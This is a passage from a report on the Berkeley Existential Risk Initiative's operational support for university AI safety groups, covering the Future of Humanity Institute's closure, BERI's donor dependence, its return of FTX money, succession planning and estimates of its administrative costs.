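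Fundraising needs the most care. A page headed "Donate to our Berkeley lab" may make donors think they're giving to the university. The page should name the charity that will receive the money and explain that it is independent. The university's own fundraisers are most likely to notice a misleading page, particularly if they have been seeking a gift from the same donor.

### The university's case against parallel administration

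A group can follow all these rules and still worry its university. Administrators worry about losing overhead, but they also have concerns that charging for desk space won't resolve.

One is liability without control. If an embedded engineer harasses a student, the university has to protect the student and may face a lawsuit. It can ban the engineer from campus, but only the nonprofit can dismiss them. The usual solution is a contract in which the nonprofit agrees to remove people at the university's request, carry insurance and cover certain losses. The promise to cover losses is only as good as the nonprofit's insurance and funds. BERI had net assets of $4.31 million at the end of 2024, much of it presumably committed to particular groups and projects. A short agreement is enough for a copy editor in another state, but if ten engineers work in a campus building, the university has a good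 case for employing them itself.

Administrators also have to think about fairness between colleagues. Two people might do the same work, one on the university's pay scale and the other on a nonprofit's. In its 2017 proposal, BERI hoped eventually to offer researchers "essentially any amenity that a company could provide to its staff", such as office snacks and help booking travel. A doctoral student in the lab next door might well resent this. But the nonprofit's employee may be the one who is worse off, with higher pay but a poor pension and no union. A nonprofit can reduce the problem by setting pay close to the university's for similar jobs, but that makes it harder to recruit engineers whom the university can't afford.

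The objection about donor influence is harder to answer. Private donors already influence universities by choosing what to fund, but a university can see the terms of a gift made to it and turn the money down. A donor who gives through a nonprofit can enlarge one part of a department without anyone in the department agreeing to it. BERI planned to choose projects for their likely impact, record which requests it accepted and why, and share that record with funders in confidence but not publish it. A funder could therefore know more about a lab's requests than the head of its department did.

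Professors can answer that they accept the help voluntarily and that academic freedom includes choosing whom to work with. That is a good reply to an administrator who dislikes the research, but it doesn't justify keeping the help secret. If the group sends its department a yearly list of embedded staff, large purchases and the donors who paid for them, the department can at least object before it depends on the money.

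The best general argument for outside help is that some of the work wouldn't exist without it. Researchers who replied to BERI's 2022 survey estimated that this was true of about a third of the projects BERI had helped with, though they had a reason to speak well of a free service. University staff don't always see outside helpers as rivals. Berkeley's staff weren't available for CHAI's first workshop, which was held outside office hours and at short notice, so BERI sent an event coordinator. A Berkeley administrator, Gianna Kone, wrote that a regular helper who knew the university's contacts and policies could fill such gaps. BERI chose her testimonial for its grant proposal, so it doesn't represent administrators in general. But her condition was sensible, because a helper who doesn't know the policies creates more work for university staff.

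### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy that studied existential risks, including those from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted nineteen years. Its conflict with the faculty is unusually well documented, but nearly everyone who has spoken about it worked for the institute.

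The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Anders Sandberg (2024), who joined the institute in 2006 and stayed until it closed. He warns that his history is biased and incomplete. By his account, the institute began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Much of the later growth depended on a donation from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the donation, worth up to £13.3 million, as the largest in the faculty's history. The donors committed £6 million at the start and earmarked more for recruiting staff.

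The institute therefore needed the faculty to hire people before it could use much of the money. According to Sandberg, the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze hiring altogether, so a large part of the grant remained unspent.

Getting access to approved money could also be slow. One small grant took 308 emails to make available after the funder and the university had both approved it, and staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing that many emails. Carrick Flynn, who handled the grant, confirmed the number in a comment on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a forum post about Sandberg's report. The emails aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how many came from the faculty's procedures and how many from mistakes or missing information at the institute.

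The faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, according to the closure statement on the institute's website. The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed many of the staff, dates the hiring freeze to late that year, and his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) reports that the faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions. The fundraising freeze may not have been total either, since Open Philanthropy gave $3,121,861 through the university for the institute's early-career programs, in a grant labeled 2021.

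The institute's largest team left Oxford in 2021. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. Tanya Singh, a senior operations manager who had sometimes worked more than 20 hours a day, left that month, and the faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. The institute also became unable to update its own website that year.

In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it. One commenter in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* recalled being consulted, before the controversy, for a review of the institute's position at Oxford, and said relations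 were already "highly dysfunctional" then. The institute may still have lost allies over the scandal when it needed them.

In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on April 16, 2024.

### Who was to blame

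Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure after doing so. It also recognized the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the university's reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He asked whether the old email had played a part, and the university said it had not. Oxford hasn't contradicted his account, and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment.

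Bostrom says his way of working clashed with the faculty's, because the faculty was used to replacing a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another one, while he wanted to hire quickly in new subjects and work with companies. In Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he says he wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were making it harder to run. Every former staff member Ough interviewed thought the freezes were meant to throttle the institute. They saw the effects first-hand, but nobody has produced a document showing this intention.

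There is also good evidence that the institute treated the faculty badly. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and traveled without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These are small things, but an administrator who has to chase a group over a phone bill is less likely to trust it with an exception to the hiring rules.

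Some of the strongest criticism of the institute comes from people who worked there. Sandberg admits that it didn't invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped manage the institute for four years, commented on Pablo's post that both sides had contributed to the breakdown. He thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause. He also thought he had partly repaired relations with the faculty while he was there, which suggests the breakdown wasn't inevitable.

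Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a program for young researchers at the institute, made a similar complaint in his August 2021 resignation letter. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university, which was worried about donors' influence, took this badly.

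The Global Priorities Institute, another young group in the same faculty with an interest in the long-term future, was still operating when FHI closed. Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. The faculty evidently accepted some research of this kind, so its rules alone probably don't explain FHI's closure. FHI was also larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. A faculty with few administrators might struggle to manage such a group even if everyone got along.

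### What outside organizations did for the institute

BERI worked with the institute, but there is little public evidence of what it did. In mid-2017, BERI had "a few small projects" in development with the institute. Its research director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, hoped that Oxford would benefit more as BERI grew. BERI's *Mission* (2021) still listed the institute among the groups it worked with. Neither source gives an amount or names anyone BERI hired for the institute. Sandberg's history and his advice to successors don't mention BERI or any other outside help with operations.

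The institute also had its own English charity, which existed partly to support it and has a Charity Commission register entry, *Future of Humanity Foundation*. Bostrom chaired the charity, and its other trustees included Singh and Jaan Tallinn, the donor who had funded BERI's early grants. It became a company in March 2020 and a registered charity that November. If Ough's date for the hiring freeze is right, the founders set up the company before the freeze, though perhaps because of earlier difficulties. In the year to March 2022, it received £270,350 and spent £72,820. The entry doesn't show what the money was spent on, but £72,820 would have paid for only one or two people.

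Larger sums went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity connected with effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 through it for the institute's administrative and operational expenses. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* records another £1.5 million in December 2022 for office space that the institute shared with other organizations. The building had a nap room, but the institute's staff couldn't use it because they were university employees and had to follow Oxford's rules even in an office that outside donors paid for.

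None of this shows whether outside help hastened or delayed the closure. It may have done a little of both, since extra administrators could have kept projects going longer, and a separate charity and office could have made the institute seem less a part of Oxford. Nobody involved has said publicly that either happened.

A support nonprofit might have saved one lost project. In 2020, Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to expand it to provide medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a donor offered the money. According to Ough, accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers. A charity could have received the money and hired the engineers within weeks. It is unclear whether anyone asked BERI, or whether Oxford would have let its researchers run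 the project that way.

### What a charity could not provide

Even if the university's real reason for the closure was a lack of administrative capacity, outside administrators could have given only limited help, because the faculty made the most important decisions. BERI could have put an engineer on its own payroll, but it couldn't renew an Oxford researcher's contract, lift a hiring freeze or make the faculty accept a grant.

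The institute's leaders seem to have understood this, because their rescue plans were mostly about its place in the university. They discussed handing its management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection. They suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, though there is no public evidence for this.

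Sandberg advises anyone building a similar institute to shield researchers from bureaucracy as far as possible without ignoring institutional politics. He recommends finding friendly people in the university who can explain each side to the other. He also thinks a growing group needs more internal structure than his institute had. The forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes a reflection that an organization's relations with its surroundings have to grow along with it.

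A support nonprofit can make this work easier to neglect. Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized the institute for praising administrators who worked extreme hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary. Outside staff could also hide such problems. If BERI handles every request that a department would find awkward, the professor may go a year without speaking to the department's administrator, and the department has no reason to improve its process.

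One case can't show how often this happens, and Oxford's side is mostly missing. The narrower lesson is that a charity that hires people and buys things for a group still can't give the group standing in its faculty. The professor has to earn that standing, for example by meeting the department's administrator every few months, answering compliance questions promptly, and discussing a large grant before the donor announces it. If the grant will pay for ten new university posts, the professor should also ask who will process the hiring and budget for that person's salary.

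## Planning for the loss of a funder, a host or key staff

When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, no outside charity could renew its researchers' contracts. A group that relies on a support nonprofit can also lose a donor, the nonprofit itself, or the one person at the nonprofit who knows how its payments work. Agreeing on what should happen in each case is much easier at the start, while everyone still wants the arrangement to work.

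### What to agree on at the start

Suppose a lab has $120,000 at a nonprofit and spends $12,000 a month, of which $10,000 pays for an engineer. It seems to have ten months left. But if the engineer's contract promises three months' notice, the nonprofit will still owe $30,000 after the lab decides to stop, plus perhaps $5,000 for unused leave and subscriptions it can't cancel. If B is the balance, m the monthly spending and K the cost of closing down, the lab has to give notice after

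t = (B − K) / m

months. Here that is about seven months. If the lab waits until the end of the ninth, the nonprofit will have $12,000 left to pay a $35,000 bill.

US employers generally don't have to give notice before ending a job, so an engineer is entitled to it only if the contract includes it. Many European countries require notice by law, which matters to BERI because it had 25 workers in Europe in 2024, according to Siviq. An engineer on an H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

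The nonprofit should also promise the group some notice before it stops helping. One month is too little if the group has to find another provider, since BERI's application rounds stayed open for about seven weeks. Six months would be reasonable for a group with employees.

The nonprofit can grant unspent money to another charity or a university for the same purpose. The agreement should name a likely recipient, and the donor should approve it in advance. If $50,000 goes to Berkeley as a research gift, the university will take $5,250 of it as a levy. If the professor changes universities, the old university has no claim on money held at a nonprofit.

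Equipment is often worth less than people expect by the time a dispute over it arises. BERI's equipment cost $708,508, but its book value at the end of 2024 was $385,903. BERI's staff work remotely, so most of this equipment is probably computing hardware for research groups, perhaps including CHAI's cluster. BERI wrote off $174,545 that year, and at that rate the rest will have no book value in a little over two years. A nonprofit therefore gives up little by promising to give a lab its server after four or five years.

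### How much BERI depends on a few donors

By July 2022, BERI had received about $17 million, according to its EA Forum entry. Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about 70 percent of it. If the fund's grants were also Tallinn's money, as its first $2 million was, he had supplied about half of the $17 million.

It is harder to identify the donors behind more recent grants. Many large donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants and the charity pays them. Tax filings then name the charity that paid. Grantable, a grants database, lists these payments to BERI, in millions of dollars:

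| Paid by | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 5.17 | 4.81 | 1.51 |
| National Philanthropic Trust | 0.21 | 0.65 | 1.11 |
| Vanguard Charitable | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Founders Pledge | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Future of Life Institute | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Good Ventures | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Others | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total | 5.70 | 6.37 | 4.46 |

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's share of BERI's funding fell from 91 percent to 34 percent in two years. The foundation pays out money for several donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, so the fall may overstate how much BERI reduced its dependence on a single source. Part of the fall probably reflects the departure of MATS, the research training program. In June 2024, Coefficient Giving paid $3 million directly to MATS through the same foundation, close to the $3.3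 million drop in the foundation's payments to BERI.

Many of the grants are also for particular projects. The Future of Life Institute's $365,000 was for BERI's work with CHAI. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $100,000 for general support but $1,008,127 for MATS. A donor can pay for a great deal of research through BERI while contributing little to the staff who administer it. BERI also earned $673,250 in program fees in 2024, up from $279,826 in 2023, but this was still only 12 percent of its revenue.

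BERI can't use most of its net assets as reserves. Donors had restricted $3.42 million of the $4.31 million it held at the end of 2024 to particular purposes or periods. If the unrestricted remainder included all of BERI's equipment, about $506,000 was left to use freely, and some of that may have been money that others still owed it. That sum would have covered about 15 months of management costs, but less than one month of total spending.

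A group that keeps money in two places can still depend on a single funder. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted $799,000 to the UC Berkeley Foundation for CHAI and $247,000 to BERI for its work with CHAI. If the fund had stopped supporting CHAI, both accounts would have lost income.

### How BERI returned its FTX money

A group can also lose money it has already received if the donor goes bankrupt. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. FTX's charitable arm, which included a grantmaking program called the Future Fund, had funded a lot of AI safety work that year. Under US law, the managers of a bankrupt company's estate can often reclaim gifts the company made while insolvent, even from recipients who did nothing wrong.

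On February 12, 2024, Elizabeth Cooper posted "BERI Returns All FTX Funds" on the EA Forum. BERI had reached a settlement with the FTX estate, and it shared the outcome partly because other forum readers might face similar claims.

The sum was probably $389,745. BERI's 2023 tax return, on Siviq, lists that amount as "return of grant funds" without naming the funder. BERI records costs when it incurs them, so it could have charged a settlement to 2023 and paid it early in 2024. Its unpaid bills rose from $224,433 to $875,684 during 2023 and fell back to $237,080 in 2024, which fits this explanation. But the EA Forum's entry listed only $100,000 from the Future Fund in July 2022. The rest must have come later or from another part of FTX, unless some of the refund went to a different donor.

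BERI had both legal and moral reasons to repay. In a forum discussion after the collapse, someone who evidently spoke for BERI wrote that it would return money made by immoral means, even if that meant canceling the projects the money paid for. The writer wasn't sure which money counted, since some of FTX's profits might have been legitimate. The estate's claim made this question less important, because BERI might have had to repay the money anyway.

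There is little sign that the repayment hurt BERI's groups as a whole. It equaled more than half of BERI's unrestricted funds at the start of 2023, yet those funds fell by only $27,516 that year. BERI may not have spent all the FTX money, or other income may have made up for the loss. Its total spending doubled and it took on more new groups than ever. The accounts can't show whether a particular lab lost a project.

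Other organizations dealt with the same problem in different ways:

- GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had directed a $1.5 million grant of FTX money to other charities. It repaid $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds, so those charities didn't have to return anything.
- Effective Ventures repaid $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022. It used only FTX's money and money from donors who supported that use, so donations to its projects were safe.
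- The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent little of its grant and had other donors. ARC's *Funding from FTX* describes returning the grant as a straightforward decision, but a harder one for groups that had already spent theirs. It eventually returned the money, less legal and administrative costs.

Keeping the money at a university wouldn't have avoided the problem. Stanford agreed to return millions of dollars in FTX gifts (Pollard and Randles, 2023). Some researchers at leading universities never received grants that FTX had promised them, according to a Reuters story summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

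A lab should ask which account its nonprofit would use to repay a failed donor. Ideally, the nonprofit would first use the unspent part of that donor's gift, then its general reserves, and never another lab's restricted gifts. A lab can also protect itself by promising jobs only after the money for them has arrived.

### The overlap with the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's grants program, which Tallinn had financed. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organizes applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Critch oversaw the transfer of Tallinn's grantmaking out of BERI and was likely to continue advising him, according to *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Griffes, 2019).

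Critch thus helped run both a charity and a fund that supported it. A 2021 review of AI safety charities described the fund's advisers as the people on BERI's board. Sawyer Bernath, then BERI's director, replied that this was not strictly true. The fund's two listed advisers were Critch and someone who had left BERI's board earlier that year, while the board consisted of Critch, Bernath and Jess Riedel. Bernath had never taken part in the fund's work and thought doing so would be a major conflict of interest, since BERI received a lot of money through the fund's grant rounds. The reviewer corrected the text.

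Bernath was right about the membership, but his argument applies to Critch too. An adviser might unintentionally judge his own charity generously or a rival charity harshly. BERI doesn't pay Critch, but people can be partial to an organization they founded. Donors make the final decisions, although they presumably give weight to the advice.

BERI's conflict-of-interest policy requires its directors and senior staff to disclose their interests every year, and BERI told the tax authorities that it monitors compliance. Two of its three voting board members counted as independent in 2024. Critch was probably one of them despite his role at the fund, because the tax form defines independence mainly in terms of pay and business dealings. These safeguards apply within BERI, but the greater risk is in how the fund evaluates BERI. The most useful safeguard would be for Critch to take no part in judging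 applications from BERI or its close competitors. An applicant or donor could reasonably ask the fund whether it has such a rule.

### Depending on one or two staff

For most of its time as a service provider, BERI had one person running it. In July 2022, when BERI was working with 22 research groups, Bernath advertised for the first core hire since his own three years earlier, in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (sawyer, 2022). Cooper started in the job about nine months later. Until then, BERI had no other core employee to run payroll if Bernath fell ill.

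The next change of director went more smoothly. Cooper and Bernath worked together for about a year and a half before she took over. Bernath now works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, according to FAR.AI's *Sawyer Bernath*. He has stayed on BERI's board, so Cooper can still ask him about past decisions, such as why BERI agreed to an unusual payment.

BERI was also looking for a new deputy in October 2024 and described this as its second core hire in five years. It is unclear whether anyone took the job. In its April 2026 advertisement, BERI called the post "an explicit succession position." It allows one to two years for learning the work, about as long as Cooper had.

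A successor solves only part of the problem, because if one person does the work of five or six, BERI will depend on the deputy as heavily as it once depended on Bernath. BERI expected to hire several more people within a year, which would help more, particularly if one of them could do the accounts.

Keeping such people may be difficult. In 2024, BERI paid an embedded policy analyst a base salary of $212,733. Bernath, who ran the organization for most of that year, earned $150,352, about the top of the range advertised for the next deputy. An able deputy could probably earn more elsewhere, so donors who want BERI to last should fund its core staff as well as research projects.

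Small teams can also miss deadlines. Cause IQ, a nonprofit database, listed BERI's California charity registration as delinquent on March 5, 2025, a few months after the change of director. This status usually means that a report or fee is late, and BERI may have fixed it soon afterwards. But a delinquent charity is not allowed to operate or raise money in California. Funders can check the current status in the state's public registry before making a grant.

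A group should name someone to approve payroll if the director is away for three weeks, and give that person access to the bank account and the payroll system. The group should also keep its own copies of contracts, donor terms and quarterly balances, so that another nonprofit could take over without reconstructing them.

### How people and projects have left

People and projects can outgrow an arrangement or stop being eligible for it. The survey respondent who lost BERI's help after leaving a supported group told BERI that it would have been "really useful" to stay or to have its help for longer. BERI has good reason to limit its help to groups it has accepted, but a transition period of three to six months would cost it little.

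MATS made a much larger and more orderly exit when it moved to its own charity in 2024. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI sent it $1,000 on January 29, 2024, presumably to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 followed in May and June, and a final $450,000 in March 2025.

BERI kept paying for MATS after the new charity opened. Only about half of its 2024 spending on the program was grants, and the other $1.59 million went on things such as staff, travel and rent. A gradual exit like this is expensive to administer because two organizations have to keep accounts for one program, but it avoids moving every employee and contract on the same day.

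Becoming independent did not reduce MATS's reliance on its main donor. MATS lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which $20 million (96 percent) came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. MATS now controls its own money and can grow without overloading BERI, but if those donors withdrew, it would have to cut most of its program.

Kevin Esvelt, whose research group at MIT had support from BERI, co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, while remaining a professor at MIT. This arrangement can suit a lab in which only some of the work has outgrown the university, because the students and experiments can stay while the nonprofit employs full-time staff. The professor must then disclose the outside role and keep the two budgets separate. BERI's 2024 tax return lists a grant of $24,655 to SecureBio, but it is unclear whether this was leftover project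 money.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, began inside the Future of Humanity Institute and left Oxford in 2021. It could then hire without waiting for the philosophy faculty, and it had already left when the institute closed three years later. Effective Ventures sponsored it at first, so the centre's staff didn't have to set up a full administration right away. But a sponsor can also stop hosting, as Effective Ventures later decided to do, and the organizations it sponsored then needed new legal homes.

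### When independence is the better answer

A project should consider independence when it has its own leadership and steady funding, and most of its staff already work for the nonprofit. It should also be able to do without what a university provides, such as doctoral students, an ethics board and a well-known name. MATS met these conditions better than most university labs because it was a training program with its own directors.

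The cost is easiest to judge against a sponsor's fee. An independent charity needs at least one good operations manager. At $130,000 a year, the middle of BERI's range for its deputy, the salary and payroll tax come to about $140,000. BERI also spent about $85,000 on accounting, legal fees and insurance in 2024. If C is the yearly cost of administration and f the sponsor's fee, independence costs the same as sponsorship at a budget of

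B = C / f.

With C at $225,000 and a 15 percent fee, the break-even budget is $1.5 million a year. A new charity would probably have simpler accounts than BERI's, and if its outside costs were half as large, the break-even budget would fall to about $1.2 million. A project with a smaller budget than that would spend more on administration and less on research if it left its sponsor. A group that gets BERI's services free saves no fee by leaving, so it would need a reason other than saving money.

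Founding a charity also takes time that researchers would otherwise spend on research. MATS's public documents include articles of incorporation, bylaws, a tax exemption application and policies on whistleblowers and conflicts of interest, all of which someone had to prepare. It helped that MATS had created the new charity before the large transfers began. A project should do the same and keep its sponsor until the charity has its tax exemption, a bank account, insurance and a working payroll.

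None of this makes sense for a group that holds as little money at BERI as MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group does. If BERI closed, the group would mainly need another charity willing to take over a small balance, and it could ask one now whether it would.

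## Judging whether the support is worth its cost

Most of the public evidence on whether the help is worth having comes from BERI's January 2022 survey of 58 collaborators, 28 of whom replied anonymously.

### What the researchers said

BERI asked respondents to think about their own projects that it had helped with.

| Share of projects | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Probably wouldn't have happened without BERI | 35% |
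| Would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the researcher's time or effort | 54% |
| BERI made slower or more difficult | 1% |

Going by the first two answers, about 11 percent of projects would have gone much the same without BERI. The 1 percent figure comes from one person's answer. Of the 23 people who answered that question, 22 said none and one said 20 percent, which averages to 0.9 percent.

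BERI gave every respondent equal weight, however many projects they had, which can distort the average. Suppose one professor had a single project, which depended entirely on BERI, and another had 19 projects, of which two did. Their answers would be 100 percent and 11 percent, for an average of about 55 percent, but only 3 of the 20 projects (15 percent) depended on BERI. The average could also be too low, if the respondents with the most projects depended on BERI the most. A $30 subscription and a full-time engineer may also each count as one project.

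Thirty people didn't reply. If none of their projects had depended on BERI, the average for all 58 would fall from 35 to 17 percent, and if all of them had, it would rise to 69 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is a good reason to treat the 35 percent as a rough estimate.

The answers may also have been too favorable. BERI chose whom to ask and favored people it had helped recently, so researchers who had stopped using BERI had less chance to say why. It ran the survey itself, and most respondents presumably wanted to keep a free service. With about two respondents per collaboration, some may also have doubted that they were anonymous. To protect their anonymity, BERI removed identifying details from the comments and left out one comment altogether.

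A deeper problem is that respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI. A professor who has never asked the university to hire a contractor abroad doesn't know how long it would take. It is also unclear whether "without BERI" means without the donor's money too. If a donor gave $20,000 through BERI for a workshop, the workshop may have needed the money but not BERI, since the donor might have given it to the university instead.

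The claim that BERI saved people time is more credible than the claim that a third of their projects depended on BERI, because people could see the time savings for themselves.

The written comments fit this reading. Most are about speed and lack of fuss, and one researcher valued help with processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Half of the ten published compliments praise the researcher's contact at BERI. In most cases that was probably Bernath, since he was running BERI alone. The survey therefore partly reflects the work of someone who has since left the job. There was little criticism, though one respondent found BERI's advice only "90% good" and sometimes wished they had followed their own intuition.

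### Later surveys and better ones

BERI ran another collaborator survey in 2024. Cooper recommended it to job applicants in her October 2024 post for BERI, but the results seem hard to find now that BERI has a new website. A funder should ask for them, because BERI had 37 university groups by then and one more core employee. If the share of projects that depended on BERI did not fall while the number of groups more than doubled, that would be a good sign. The comparison would be valid only if BERI asked the same questions and chose respondents in a similar way.

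Other funders have run stronger surveys. *How We Are Using Our Grantees' Gift of Feedback* describes one for Echidna Giving, which funds girls' education. An outside organization, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, surveyed Echidna's grantees and got 97 responses, a response rate of 90 percent, compared with 48 percent for BERI. An outside surveyor can also promise grantees more convincingly that the funder won't find out who said what.

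The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation (2024), a British funder, heard from applicants it had turned down. Their main complaint about barriers to funding was the lack of an existing connection, which current grantees would be unlikely to raise.

BERI could get better evidence by asking the new groups it rejected in its 2021 and 2023 application rounds what became of the work they had wanted help with. If most of them finished it roughly on time anyway, the 35 percent is probably too high. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since BERI presumably picked the more promising groups, but it would be based on what people did without help instead of what they imagine they would have done.

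### What BERI's administration costs

BERI's 2024 tax return, on Siviq, shows the same total spending as its audited accounts and divides it into programs, management and fundraising. Management and fundraising came to $417,333. After subtracting $16,509 for a returned grant, this is 5.6 cents per dollar of program spending. The 2023 return, also on Siviq, gives 5.7 cents after subtracting that year's much larger refund.

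These figures are probably too low for a comparison with a university's overhead or a sponsor's fee. BERI counts nearly all its legal and accounting fees as program spending, and the return doesn't show how it divided each employee's pay. A fuller estimate for 2024 needs some assumptions:

- Bernath and Cooper were the only core staff, and all their pay counts as administration, including the time they spent helping groups. Their pay and benefits came to $289,963, and the employer's payroll tax adds about $21,256.
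- All legal and accounting fees count as administration, which adds $70,959.
- The other management costs that aren't for staff, such as insurance and travel, add $81,394.
- The returned grant doesn't count, and no embedded staff did central administration.

The total is $463,572. The amount per dollar depends on MATS, the training program that was moving to its own charity that year.

| Estimate for 2024 | Administration | Spending it supported | Cost per dollar |
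|---|---|---|---|
| BERI's own categories | $400,824 | $7.15 million | 5.6 cents |
| Fuller estimate, all programs | $463,572 | $7.09 million | 6.5 cents |
| Fuller estimate, university work only | $463,572 | $3.87 million | 12 cents |

The last row is unfair to BERI because it assigns none of the core staff's time to MATS, and somebody had to handle the program's payroll and the move. But the middle row is too generous, because half of BERI's spending on MATS was grants, and sending $500,000 to another charity takes far less work than spending it on flights and contractors. The true figure for university work is probably between 6.5 and 12 cents.

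For comparison, Berkeley's 10.5 percent levy on research gifts comes to 11.7 cents for each dollar left to spend, and Educopia's 15 percent fee comes to 17.6 cents. BERI seems no more expensive than either, though a levy or fee may not match what the administration actually costs.

BERI describes its university services as free, but its income from program fees in 2024 was about 45 percent higher than this estimate of its administrative costs. The fees may have come from MATS or from universities repaying BERI for staff, but the return doesn't list the payers. A donor paying for BERI's core staff has reason to ask who else is paying for them.

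### The cost per group and per hour

If BERI supported 37 university groups throughout 2024 and they accounted for all its administrative costs, those costs were about $12,500 per group. If administrative costs were instead proportional to spending, the university groups' share was 55 percent, or about $6,900 per group. Both figures are too high if more groups joined during the year.

Even the lower figure is large compared with the $10,000 a year that MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group gets through BERI. A group with so little to spend surely needs less help than average, but BERI could easily spend more on administering some of its smallest groups than those groups spend on research.

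Cooper's record of her time helps in estimating the cost of a single request. Over 12 months, she spent 35 percent of her time on direct support for university groups, 23 percent on general management and administration, 15 percent on finance, 8 percent on external communications, and 5 percent on professional development. The other 14 percent went to work such as human resources, fundraising and travel.

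If Bernath divided his time in the same way and both of them worked 2,080 hours a year, together they gave university groups 1,456 hours of direct support. If the $463,572 was all for those groups, each hour of support cost $318. Some of the finance work, such as approving the groups' card payments, also helps them directly. Counting all the finance work as support lowers the cost to $223 an hour.

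At those rates, half an hour spent setting up a $30 subscription costs $111 to $159. A 20-hour hiring round, as assumed for the Princeton assistant, costs about $4,500 to $6,400, although the salary for those hours is only $1,250. These figures are too high to the extent that MATS took up core staff time, and too low if Bernath, as director, spent less time than Cooper on direct support.

A donor deciding whether to keep BERI running should use these full costs. For a single extra request, such as a professor asking for one more subscription, the relevant cost is closer to the $67 an hour for Cooper's pay and payroll tax, because BERI's audit costs the same either way. This applies only while BERI's staff have time to spare, since after that an extra request delays someone else's.

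Combining the survey with the accounts gives a rough administrative cost for new work. If 35 percent of the spending depended on BERI, as well as 35 percent of the projects, then donors paid 19 to 34 cents in administration for each dollar of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. At 17 percent, the low end of the survey's range, they paid roughly 40 to 70 cents. These figures leave out the time BERI saved on work that would have happened anyway, which may well be the larger benefit.

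### What funders and reviewers have said

Funders have mostly explained what they hoped BERI would do and said very little about what it achieved. The earliest example is the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), published when BERI was about a month old. The fund thought that a charity independent of any university could help several organizations and act faster than one inside a university. Critch had asked for $50,000 and the fund gave $14,838.02. The fund may have given all the money it had, since BERI was the only recipient in that round and the amount is oddly exact, though the smaller grant could also be a sign of doubt.

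Open Philanthropy began with the impression that universities struggle to spend flexibly. It doesn't seem to have published any assessment of whether BERI solved that problem, but it kept giving. Its $70,000 for the university collaboration program came in October 2023, six years after its first grant, and its $713,000 for work on AI standards followed earlier support in April 2022. A repeat grant is better evidence than a first one because the funder has seen some results by then. But a funder that likes a group's research might renew a grant even if it finds the group's administrator mediocre.

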